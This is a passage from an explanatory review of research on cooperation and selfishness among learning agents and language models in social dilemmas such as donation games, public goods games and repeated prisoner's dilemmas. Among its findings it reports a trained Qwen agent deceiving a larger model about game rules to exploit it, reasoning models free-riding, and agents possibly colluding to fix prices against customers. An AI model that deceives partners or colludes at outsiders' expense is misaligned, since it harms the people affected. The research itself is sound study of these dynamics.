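V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The expected step depends on θ₁, because what the first agent does affects what the second learns. This adds a term to the update, the product of two effects: that of the partner's settings on the agent's reward, and that of the agent's settings on the partner's learning. For example, an agent that answers defection with defection makes defecting less profitable for its partner. The partner's next step is then towards cooperation, which benefits the agent.

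Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and their behaviour matched tit for tat 81% of the time. When a LOLA learner was paired with a naive one, the LOLA learner received −1.28 and the naive learner received −1.54. Switching from naive learning to LOLA therefore raised an agent's own reward whichever method its partner used. In a grid game, an agent that took one of the other agent's coins gained 1 point and the other agent lost 2. Naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour.

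All these agents received only their own rewards. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) takes the result to show that self-interested agents can reach the best joint outcome with a suitable learning rule. However, LOLA depends on repeated play. In the one-shot donation game, the partner's payoff is bx − cy. Its slope with respect to y is −c for every x, so the agent cannot influence what its partner learns. The extra term is therefore zero, and both agents still learn to defect.

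The method also needs the partner's settings or an estimate of them. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents infer each other's settings from behaviour, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%. *COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA for assuming that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet.

### Language models trained in social dilemmas

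Unlike the small networks in those experiments, which began with random settings, language models begin with habits from human text and from their developers' training, and these often include cooperating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits survive training on individual reward. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

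One game is a prisoner's dilemma with the actions relabelled A and B. In another, Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many of ten coins to keep. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If the proposals total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them.

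Trust-and-Split contains a donation game with a very large benefit. If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, it gives up 5 points and the other gains 50 more. Players who take turns being generous in this way average 50 points per round instead of 27.5.

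Training made a player's text more likely if it led to more reward than the same player got in other games with the same random conditions. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out doing better than mutual defection but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while and then declined, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy strategies. In Trust-and-Split, players honestly told each other which hand they held and then asked for every coin. Generosity did not last even when the benefit was ten times the cost, as expected if the slope is −c.

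Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA that needs less computation. It adjusts the credit for an action according to how good the action was for the partner and how well the agent has recently done. Helping the partner earns more credit when the agent has recently done well and less when it has done badly, which encourages reciprocity. The table gives average rewards per round for agents paired with copies of themselves.

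| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always greedy | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| After training on own reward | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| After Advantage Alignment | 3.0 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Full cooperation | 3 | about 128 | 50 |

Advantage Alignment did not always work. In a larger set of eight runs, two ended in greedy play. When the team tried the method on Olmo, a model from another family, Olmo's output became malformed.

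Players in Split No-Comm are prompted to maximise their own total points. This instruction was present throughout training, so it cannot by itself explain why the models became greedier, although training may have taught them to follow it more effectively. Trust-and-Split provides better evidence that the reward mattered. There, Piche and colleagues repeated the training, changing only the reward, so that each player received the sum of both players' rewards. The resulting agents averaged 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum, but against agents trained on their own reward they received 17.5 to the others' 50.6.

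Prompting without training had a weaker effect. An untrained model told to play tit for tat roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games. This doesn't show whether a cooperative prompt could restore cooperation in a model after training on its own reward. A developer would have to test the trained model with several prompts.

What an agent learned also depended on its training partner. A Qwen agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it within about 50 training steps. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. But a new agent trained on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. As in the repeated donation game, cooperating earned more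 reward against a partner that reciprocated.

### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before they answer, have raised a related concern. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put groups of seven agents running the same model through 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. This leaves the contributor 0.77 tokens worse off but raises the group's total by 0.6.

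Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompts contained the rules and the history but no goal.

In the study, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. Four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and none of their agents free-rode. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69% of cases, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 and free-rode in 51%. For o3-mini, the rate of free-riding was 7% at the low reasoning setting, zero at the medium one and 30% at the high one.

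These figures are weaker evidence than the training experiments. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways besides reasoning, so it cannot show that a particular kind of training caused the free-riding. The o1-preview and high-setting o3-mini figures each come from a single run. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Isolating the effect of training would require testing the same model with the same prompts before and after it was trained to reason.

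### Are these agents selfish by design?

In the one-shot donation game, it is unsurprising that an agent rewarded only for its own payoff learns to be selfish. The slope of −c follows directly from the reward, so an experiment that confirms it adds little to what we know about learning.

A developer can choose an individual reward without thinking about other agents. Someone who trains a purchasing agent will naturally reward it for buying cheaply, and this becomes an individual reward in a social dilemma only once the agent's behaviour affects other agents. Piche and colleagues similarly say that greedy behaviour can arise unintentionally, simply because each agent learns to improve its own results. The language models also showed some cooperative behaviour before training, and training removed it.

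Agents trained on individual reward do not always learn to act selfishly in a dilemma, though the objection also implies that they should. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi trained a population of agents on the prisoner's dilemma, each for its own reward. With random partners, the agents learned to defect. When agents could see one another's last moves and choose partners, they first learned to pick cooperators and defect against them. But after about 15,000 episodes, most cooperated and played something like tit for tat, because other agents chose cooperators more often.

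This result, together with those for LOLA and for training against a reciprocating partner, suggests that a designer who chooses individual reward makes training improve the agent's own reward, but that this choice doesn't determine whether harming others raises that reward. An agent trained this way is self-interested by design only in the sense that its reward doesn't include its effects on others.

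### Reward as a signal and as a goal

An agent may learn to act selfishly from an individual reward without having that reward as a goal. In the donation game calculation, for example, the whole agent is one number, x. Training changes x, but nothing in the agent represents a reward, an interest or a partner.

The agents in Gathering are a little closer to pursuing reward, since each picks the action that its network predicts will bring the most reward. But those predictions come from past experience, and Leibo and colleagues say that the agents have no internal variables corresponding to trust or concern for others. The researchers suggest that their model describes cooperation that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

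A language model can read the payoffs in its prompt and work out what would benefit it, so a selfish objective is possible. The training experiments do not show whether one developed. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that always asks for every coin might have learned to pursue points or merely to ask for everything, since both lead to the same proposals. Piche and colleagues tested their agents with new partners, but in the same games. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment took more than their share from unconditional cooperators in two of the games, which fits the pursuit of points. But they cooperated with unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting would have earned more.

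The explanations that reasoning models gave may not be better evidence of what they aim at. Although the prompt set no goal, o1-mini justified contributing nothing by saying that this maximised its own payoff. But Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed most, also referred to its own payoff, saying that a larger pot would benefit it and that other agents might reward its contribution. The two models may therefore differ in how they calculate the consequences as well as in what they aim at. A model's explanation may also not describe what produced its choice.

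Changing the payoffs, as suggested earlier, would also help here to tell a selfish objective from a habit. If the multiplier were 10 instead of 1.6, an agent would get back about 1.43 tokens for each token it put into a pot shared by seven agents. An agent that understood the rules and still withheld tokens would therefore not be pursuing its own payoff.

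## When cooperation wins under individual scoring

Defectors win the donation game when agents meet at random and only once, because cooperators then receive no more help than defectors. If cooperators receive enough extra help to outweigh what they give up by helping, copying agents according to their own scores will spread cooperation.

### Meeting agents of the same type

Assortment is the tendency of agents who behave alike to meet more often than they would by chance. Suppose an agent's partner is of its own type with probability r and is otherwise drawn at random from a population in which a share p cooperates.

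1. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p. Its average payoff is b[r + (1 − r)p] − c.
2. A defector meets a cooperator only by chance, with probability (1 − r)p. Its average payoff is b(1 − r)p.
3. The cooperator's advantage is the difference between these, br − c.

Cooperation therefore spreads if br > c, whatever the current mix of types. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. In their version r is relatedness, because relatives tend to carry the same genes, so help given to relatives tends to reach other helpers. With b = 2 and c = 1, r has to be above one half.

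In the earlier example, 90% of the agents cooperated at the start and each had a base score of 2. If r is 0.6, a cooperator meets other cooperators 96% of the time and a defector meets them 36% of the time. The cooperator scores 2.92 and the defector 2.72, so after one round of copying the cooperators' share rises to 90.6%. With random meetings, their share fell to 86.9%. In both cases, each agent is scored only on its own outcome.

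A developer may produce assortment without intending to. Suppose the trading firm starts each batch of copies on one server, and programs trade mostly with others on the same server. Copies of a cooperator then mostly help each other, while copies of a defector mostly meet other defectors. In the extreme case, r is 1 and every agent plays only its own copies, so cooperators get b − c and defectors get nothing. Gradient training against copies led to defection because each update treated the partner as fixed. Copying by score avoids this because the scores come from games in which the partner behaved like the agent.

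Assortment lets cooperation win only if selection compares agents from different pairs. If selection instead keeps the better scorer of each pair, matching agents tie and every mixed pair leaves a defector. Assortment then makes mixed pairs rarer, which only slows the decline of cooperation.

### Meeting the same partner again

Cooperators can also receive more help than defectors if partners meet repeatedly and respond to what happened before. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability d, so it lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average.

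Two agents that play tit for tat cooperate throughout and receive (b − c)/(1 − d) each. An agent that always defects against tit for tat receives b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat therefore resists defectors if

(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b

which simplifies to d ≥ c/b. A single defection leads to the same threshold, because it saves c now and loses b in the next round if there is one. With b = 2 and c = 1, d must be at least one half, which means games of two rounds on average.

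It is easier for tit for tat to resist defectors when nearly everyone plays it than to spread among them when it is rare. If d is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players get 10 each over a whole game. Against a defector, tit for tat loses 1 and the defector gains 2. With random meetings, tit for tat scores more than defection only if more than one agent in nine plays it. A little assortment removes this barrier, because a very rare tit-for-tat player does better than the defectors around it if more than one in eleven of its games is with another tit-for-tat player.

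Tit for tat is also less secure than the threshold suggests. In a population that plays it, agents that always cooperate do equally well, so their numbers can grow by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Wolfe and Plotkin describe earlier work in which these three strategies spread by imitation with rare mutations, and the population moved back and forth between cooperative and defecting phases.

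### Beating a partner and spreading in a population

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), an extortioner guarantees that its surplus exceeds its partner's by a fixed percentage. The surplus is what a player gets beyond the payoff from mutual defection, which is zero in the donation game.

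For example, an extortioner might cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates at rate y over a long game, the extortioner cooperates at rate 0.8y. Suppose each act of cooperation gives the other player b = 2 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator. The extortioner then averages 2y − 0.8y = 1.2y per round, and the partner averages 1.6y − y = 0.6y, so the extortioner gets twice as much as its partner for every value of y. The partner still does best by cooperating every time, because this brings it 0.6 per round and always defecting brings it nothing.

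When two extortioners meet, each cooperates only 80% as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 0. A more generous agent might always cooperate after its partner cooperates, and 40% of the time after its partner defects. Two such agents cooperate throughout and get 1 each. The average payoffs per round, for the agent named on the left, are as follows.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous agent |
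|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.92 |
| Generous agent | 0.46 | 1 |

When the two types meet, the extortioner gets 0.92 and the generous agent 0.46. But against either type of partner, a generous agent scores more than an extortioner would against the same partner. An agent's score is its total from all its meetings, so in a large population with random meetings, the generous type leaves more copies whatever the mix, even though it scores less than each extortioner it meets.

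Population size matters here, as it did for spite. If everyone plays everyone, a lone extortioner among generous agents scores highest in populations smaller than eight, ties with the others at eight, and falls behind in larger populations. In a small population, games against the extortioner make up a large share of each generous agent's games, while the extortioner itself never plays another extortioner.

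Earlier studies had found that extortion did badly in evolving populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies, which forgave defectors, came to dominate these populations, even when evolution could draw on the full set of strategies for the repeated game. Under some conditions the generous strategies outperformed the best well-known strategies, including "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that scored well and otherwise changes it.

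The result depends on extortioners having to play each other. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) paired each human subject with a computer program for many rounds, and the extortionate program outscored the generous one. The programs never played each other, so selecting programs by these scores would have favoured extortion.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution within one population, though it can help cooperation get started. Extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. The same might apply to purchasing agents that deal only with sales agents. A purchasing agent that extorts would never meet another like itself, and its developer would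 see only how much it got out of the sellers.

### Choosing partners by their record

Partner choice can produce assortment among agents that have no relatives and begin with no particular strategy. This happened in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues described earlier, where a chosen partner could not refuse to play. Agents got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. No payoff was negative, so an extra game could never lower an agent's total, and being chosen usually raised it.

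At about 2,500 episodes, agents began to pick cooperators as partners and exploit them. Being exploited lowered a cooperator's score, but cooperating also brought an agent more games than defecting did. From about episode 5,000, more agents answered defection with defection, and exploitation became less rewarding. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome.

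Two details make the result look fragile. First, the agents had to keep trying both moves at a suitable rate. Those that explored too little did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes, and too much exploration reduced cooperation at the end. Second, agents saw only each other's last move, so a tit-for-tat player that had just punished a defector looked like a defector and was less likely to be chosen in the next round. For a time, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, since the losses from keeping defectors in check fell on others.

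Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested partner choice in mixed populations of sixteen. In each population, eight agents had the same kind of reward, and each of the other eight had a different kind. The kinds included the joint payoff of both players and a reward for every defection. The selfish learners, which received only their own payoff, ended up mostly defecting in most populations. Agents with prosocial rewards generally earned less in the game itself than selfish or antisocial ones.

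One type of agent received a penalty for defecting against anyone who had cooperated in their last game. These agents learned to choose known defectors as partners, because nothing they did to a defector could incur the penalty. They cooperated with the defectors, who took advantage of them, so being chosen rewarded agents for defecting. The agents in this study did not copy one another, but if the developers had copied agents according to their game payoffs, they would have favoured these defectors. Partner choice therefore protects cooperation only if the agents who choose prefer cooperators.

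### Learners that change partners

Selfish learners can sometimes reach cooperation without choosing their partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, compared 1,000 learners in fixed pairs with 1,000 that changed partners at random after every meeting. Each meeting was a repeated prisoner's dilemma averaging 10,000 rounds, after which each learner took one small gradient step towards raising its own payoff against that partner.

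The payoff per round was 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1. With changing partners, it fell at first but then rose to 3, so the whole population had learned to cooperate, even though each learner updated using only its own payoff and ignored what its partner was learning.

All learners started with random strategies, and most moved towards defection because most partners did not reward cooperation. A few still had strategies close to tit for tat. These few met one defector after another and gained by becoming somewhat more cooperative and forgiving, while each defector that met them gained by cooperating more. A few reciprocators can influence the whole population when partners change, whereas a defector in a fixed pair has this incentive only if its one partner happens to reciprocate.

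Although encounters in this model are brief in terms of learning, each lasts thousands of rounds, which gives both players time to reward and punish. The mechanism also needs some variety at the start, since a population of unconditional defectors does not change. Small groups did not reliably reach cooperation. In a game where two players do best by settling on different actions, fixed pairs did better than changing ones.

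In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, all learners updated their strategies at the same time, each using its average payoff against the whole population. A learner's strategy was its probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates (reciprocity) and its probability of cooperating after the partner defects (forgiveness). When all 2,500 learners had the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied, with the fastest learners up to 39 times as fast as the slowest, the population moved towards generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. It forgives about half of them when cooperating gives the partner twice what the cooperator gives up.

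The slow learners make the difference because they do most of their learning after the fast ones have become defectors. At the start, each learner can raise its payoff by lowering both its reciprocity and its forgiveness, and the fast ones soon do. Once almost everyone defects, there is hardly any cooperation left to respond to, so lowering reciprocity barely raises a learner's payoff, and learning mainly reduces forgiveness. The slow learners thus become unforgiving but still return cooperation. If enough of them do, cooperating starts to raise the others' payoffs too.

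Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit for tat, 500 times with varied learning rates and 500 times with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always recovered their high reciprocity, while those with equal rates never did. Small random errors in the updates also led a population with equal rates to something like generous tit for tat, but an isolated pair of learners with such errors still ended in defection. In populations of ten, outcomes were mixed even when learning rates varied, whereas in populations of 1,000 the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates almost fully predicted the outcome.

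Both models assume that learners know exactly how a small change in strategy would affect their long-run payoff. The models show that individual reward need not lead a population to defect, but they don't show how often real training would avoid defection.

### Remembering favours

In the models so far, agents respond to a partner's last move or to its general behaviour. Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020), in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*, tested a record of favours between particular agents. They simulated 96 households that each wanted electricity in four hourly slots a day. Only 16 households could use the same slot, so the system assigned slots at random and let households swap them.

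Selfish agents accepted a swap only if it gave them a slot they wanted. Social agents also accepted swaps that made no difference to them, though under one version of the rules they did so only for agents they owed a favour. At the end of each day, some agents compared themselves with another agent drawn at random. If the other agent had got more of the slots it wanted, the first might copy its strategy, and a bigger difference made copying more likely.

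When social agents kept no record of favours, selfish agents benefited from swaps with them without giving anything back. Neither strategy disappeared in 500 simulated days, and the population often stayed close to evenly split. Selfish agents received fewer swaps and almost vanished when social agents kept a record. The copying rule was the same in both versions and compared only the agents' own results.

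In a population of social agents only, those without a record could reach the best possible allocation on the first day, given enough rounds of swaps, but those with a record needed about 100 days because they did no favours until they owed some. A social agent never gave up a slot it wanted, so the helper's loss (c in the donation game) was close to zero and even weak reciprocity could make helping worthwhile. The experiment does not show that the same record would protect agents that lose more by helping.

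### A donor game for language models

Agents that never meet again can still reward cooperation if they know how others have behaved. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. One simple form is to help anyone whose record is good enough. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes give qb > c as the condition for this strategy to resist defectors, where q is the probability of knowing the other's record. As in the conditions for assortment and repeated play, b is multiplied by a number that measures how reliably cooperation brings help in return.

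Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such a system on their own. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units and played twelve rounds in pairs, with no two agents meeting more than once. In each round, one agent gave away some of its units and the other received twice that amount. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The donor could therefore tell a stingy agent from one that had refused to help a stingy agent, which the agents in the partner-choice experiment could not do.

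After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. This continued for ten generations. Agents were prompted to maximise their own units and told that the best half would survive.

The outcome depended on the model. Over five runs each, average wealth rose substantially in three runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, with several runs improving before cooperation collapsed. The starting point also seemed to matter. In the three successful Claude runs, agents in the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their units on average. In the other two they gave 44% and 47%. (These figures do not match those for Claude in Hammond and colleagues' account of the experiment.)

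Information about others mattered, as the theory predicts. When donors saw only one step back instead of three, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. Letting agents pay to take units away from others helped Claude populations somewhat but made Gemini populations much poorer. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude agents.

It is harder to say how much of this came from selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But Vallinder and Hughes also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In Price equation terms, cooperation may have changed through transmission as well as through the covariance between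 generosity and survival. If Claude tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, cooperation could rise even if survival did not depend on wealth.

Pilgrim and colleagues make the same criticism. In their own experiment, accuracy rose even in the control runs, which replaced agents at random. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out that rewriting alone had caused some of it. Their experiment shows why the donor game needs such a control, but it cannot substitute for one, because the agents in their market could neither help nor harm one another.

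The donor game experiment used models from 2024, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how current models would behave, or what would happen if a generous model and a stingy one competed for places in the same population. It does show that cooperation can rise or fall when agents are scored individually, depending on how they respond to one another and what their successors learn from them.

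### When help does not come back

All these mechanisms fail if cooperating no longer brings an agent more help than defecting. The simplest case is when two agents are paired at random, meet only once and don't know each other's records. This is the original donation game, in which an agent always scores higher by defecting.

Anonymity has the same effect even if agents meet often, because an agent that cannot recognise a partner cannot repay it or refuse to help it. With b = 2 and c = 1, a reputation system has to identify the recipient's record more than half the time to sustain cooperation. In Brooks and colleagues' simulation, households advertised unwanted slots anonymously, but the system still had to recognise who had accepted a swap to record the favour.

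A defector can escape its record if new identities are easy to get. Suppose that agents help every stranger and refuse anyone who has defected, and that receiving help adds b to an agent's score while giving it subtracts c. If taking a new name subtracts k, a defector that does so after each round scores b − k per round, while a cooperator scores b − c. Defecting therefore scores higher whenever k is less than c. Agents could protect themselves by making newcomers give help once before they receive any. Even if k is zero, a defector that keeps changing its name then scores b − c every two rounds, half as much as an established cooperator, but honest newcomers also have to go without help at first.

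Software agents may be able to get new names easily, and selection itself can give them new ones. When the trading firm reopens an account with a copy of a profitable program, other programs see a new account with no history. If the original profited by exploiting others, they have no warning that the copy will do the same. A record attached to the program's weights or prompt, rather than to the account, would carry over to the copy.

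Retaliation also requires a victim that can respond. Vallinder and Hughes mention an agent that books many restaurant tables and cancels most of them at the last minute. A restaurant may be able to refuse the agent's next booking, but customers who found the restaurant full may never learn why, and they have no dealings with the agent that would let them retaliate. Their losses do not lower its score, even if it books often and restaurants remember it.

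Cooperation among agents can even make things worse for such outsiders. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different firms might cooperate to manipulate prices. Each agent could punish any other that undercut the agreed price, and the customers paying that price would have no way to act in the game.

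## Selecting learning rules instead of behaviour

Population-based training copies an agent's learning settings along with its behaviour, so it can also select ways of learning. Selecting on individual score can therefore favour agents that don't try to maximise their own payoff, if their way of learning ends up earning them more.

### Two timescales

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies a population whose agents use different learning rules in repeated games, such as the donation game. In the short run, each agent uses a fixed rule to adapt to one partner. In the long run, rules spread or disappear depending on the payoffs they earned.

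1. Agents form pairs at random and keep the same partner. Each starts with a random strategy consisting of five probabilities: that it cooperates in the first round, and that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.
2. At each learning step, one of the two agents tries out a slightly different strategy, in which no probability changes by more than 0.1. It keeps the new strategy if this serves the objective of its learning rule better against the partner's current strategy.
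3. After n learning steps, the agent's score is its own average payoff in the repeated game.
4. Learning rules with above-average scores increase their share of the population, as in the replicator dynamics.

A selfish learner keeps a new strategy only if it raises the learner's own payoff. Under the alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, the learner keeps a strategy that raises the two agents' joint payoff if their individual payoffs are close. If the payoffs are far apart, it keeps a strategy that narrows the gap, whichever agent is ahead.

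The switch between these objectives is gradual. At each step, the probability that the learner aims for a higher joint payoff is

exp(−g²/2σ²)

where g is the gap between the payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, this probability is 100% when there is no gap, 61% when the gap is 0.1 and only 1% when it is 0.3.

These objectives are part of the learning rule, but the strategy it produces consists only of five probabilities, none of which represents a partner's welfare or a wish for fairness.

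### What one fairness-minded learner changes

McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 pairs of selfish learners from random starting strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1. About 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation. Nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection, as most gradient learners in fixed pairs did. When one of the two learners was fairness-minded, more than 99% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation.

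The fairness-minded learner can even lead a pair out of mutual defection. Suppose both agents start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the joint payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. If it cooperates 10% of the time, it gets −0.1 and its partner gets 0.2. This raises the joint payoff from 0 to 0.1 but creates a gap of 0.3 between their payoffs, so at the next step the learner almost certainly tries to narrow the gap by giving less to a partner that defects.

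By switching between these objectives, the learner eventually finds a strategy that cooperates much more often with a cooperating partner than with a defecting one. If the difference exceeds c/b, which is one half here, the selfish partner raises its own payoff by cooperating, so it starts to cooperate and cooperation increases on both sides. Two selfish learners that start from mutual defection never escape it, because neither has a reason to accept the initial loss.

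The rule needs both objectives: raising the joint payoff and narrowing the gap between the two players' payoffs. A learner that used only the joint payoff usually ended up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. Narrowing the gap alone led to equal payoffs, but these were often low, since players who both defect also get equal payoffs. A learner that combined narrowing the gap with raising its own payoff, instead of the joint payoff, did about as badly as a selfish learner.

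### How long agents learn before they are scored

Early in learning, a fairness-minded agent has given help and received little back. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a selfish learner earns more, whether its partner is selfish or fairness-minded, if agents are scored after fewer than about 20 learning steps. The two learning rules then form their own social dilemma, in which a population of fairness-minded learners would do better than a selfish one but selection favours the selfish rule.

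With somewhat more steps, either rule takes over if it is common enough. After about 60 steps, the fairness-minded rule earns more regardless of how common each rule is. In simulations that scored agents at the end of learning, the fairness-minded rule spread from 0.1% of the population and displaced selfish learning.

This happens even though a selfish learner never scores less than a fairness-minded partner. As with generous strategies and extortion, the outcome depends on how each type does across all its partners. Both agents score about 1 if at least one is fairness-minded, while two selfish learners average about 0.06. If a share p of the population is fairness-minded, a fairness-minded agent averages about 1 and a selfish one about p + 0.06(1 − p), so the fairness-minded agent's advantage is about 0.94(1 − p).

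Selection for the fairness-minded rule is therefore strong while the rule is rare but weakens as it spreads. When 90% of agents use it, its advantage is only about 0.09, because selfish learners then mostly have partners they learn to cooperate with. In a finite population, a few selfish learners could survive for a long time by chance.

### Games in which selfish learning can prevail

McAvoy and colleagues tested both rules in other games. In a stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates and defecting if its partner defects. In a snowdrift game, each agent would rather let the other do the work but would do it alone if necessary. In the hero game, both agents gain by making different moves, but one gains more than the other. The table shows how often pairs came close to the best joint payoff, and which of the two rules selection favours if agents are scored after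 learning for a long time.

| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fairness-minded | Rule favoured after long learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | Fairness-minded |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% | Fairness-minded |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating alone lowers the joint payoff | 3% | 20% | Fairness-minded |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% | Fairness-minded |
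| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | Fairness-minded |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% | Almost neither |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | Almost neither |

The weakest result, 20%, comes from a game in which a lone cooperator loses more than its partner gains. Once both agents defect, a fairness-minded learner can't raise the joint payoff on its own, so it has no reason to start cooperating. Its rule still spreads because pairs that include it are less likely to reach mutual defection.

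In the last two games, selfish pairs already reach the best joint payoff, so the other rule offers little improvement. It also takes longer to settle, which gives selfish learning the advantage if agents are scored early. Selfish pairs often divide the payoff unequally. In the hero game, only 32% of them ended with equal payoffs, compared with over 99% of pairs with a fairness-minded learner. This inequality does not affect the replicator dynamics, which depend only on each rule's average score.

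Some ways of copying agents do respond to such inequality. In the version of the hero game that McAvoy and colleagues simulated, one agent gets 3 and the other gets 2 if they settle on different moves, while agents that take turns get 2.5 each. If a developer kept only a small top-scoring fraction of the population, most survivors would have got 3, and nearly all of these would be selfish learners from unequal pairs. The simulations don't cover this kind of selection, but it is common in machine learning.

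Selection against selfish learning also doesn't necessarily lead to fairness. McAvoy and colleagues describe a coercive learning rule under which an agent tries to get twice its partner's payoff, and raises the joint payoff only once it has reached that ratio. In the donation game, agents using this rule averaged 1.18 against selfish learners, who averaged 0.59. A fairness-minded learner gets about 1 against the same partners, so the coercive rule would initially spread faster in a population of selfish learners. Two coercive agents can't both get twice what the other gets unless both get nothing, which suggests that the rule would do worse once it was common, as extortion did. McAvoy and colleagues mention the rule only as an illustration and don't study how it evolves.

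An agent can also abandon naive selfish learning without giving any weight to its partner's payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, copying agents according to their own payoffs would have favoured LOLA learners over naive ones, even though both try to improve only their own rewards. LOLA needs its partner's settings, whereas the fairness-minded learner only has to tell whether a change in strategy brings it closer to its objective.

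### Preferences that cost something

Economists have studied a similar process in people, whose preferences may have evolved. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, an agent's preferences determine its behaviour, but its material payoff, such as money or offspring, determines whether those preferences spread. For example, an agent that dislikes unequal shares might turn down money to avoid them, but only the money it receives affects whether that dislike spreads.

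A preference that makes an agent give up payoff can survive selection if it changes what other agents do. Whether it changes their behaviour depends on what they know about the preference.

Suppose one trading program, the partner, can pass a price signal to another, the agent, which can then return the favour. As before, giving a signal lowers the giver's score by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. The agent is either selfish or reciprocating. A selfish agent never returns a signal. A reciprocating agent treats keeping a favour without returning it as a loss of 2, so it returns the signal and loses 1 instead. The loss of 2 affects its choice but not its score. The partner acts only to raise its own score.

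| | Partner gives a signal | Partner gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating agent | Agent 1, partner 1 | Agent 0, partner 0 |
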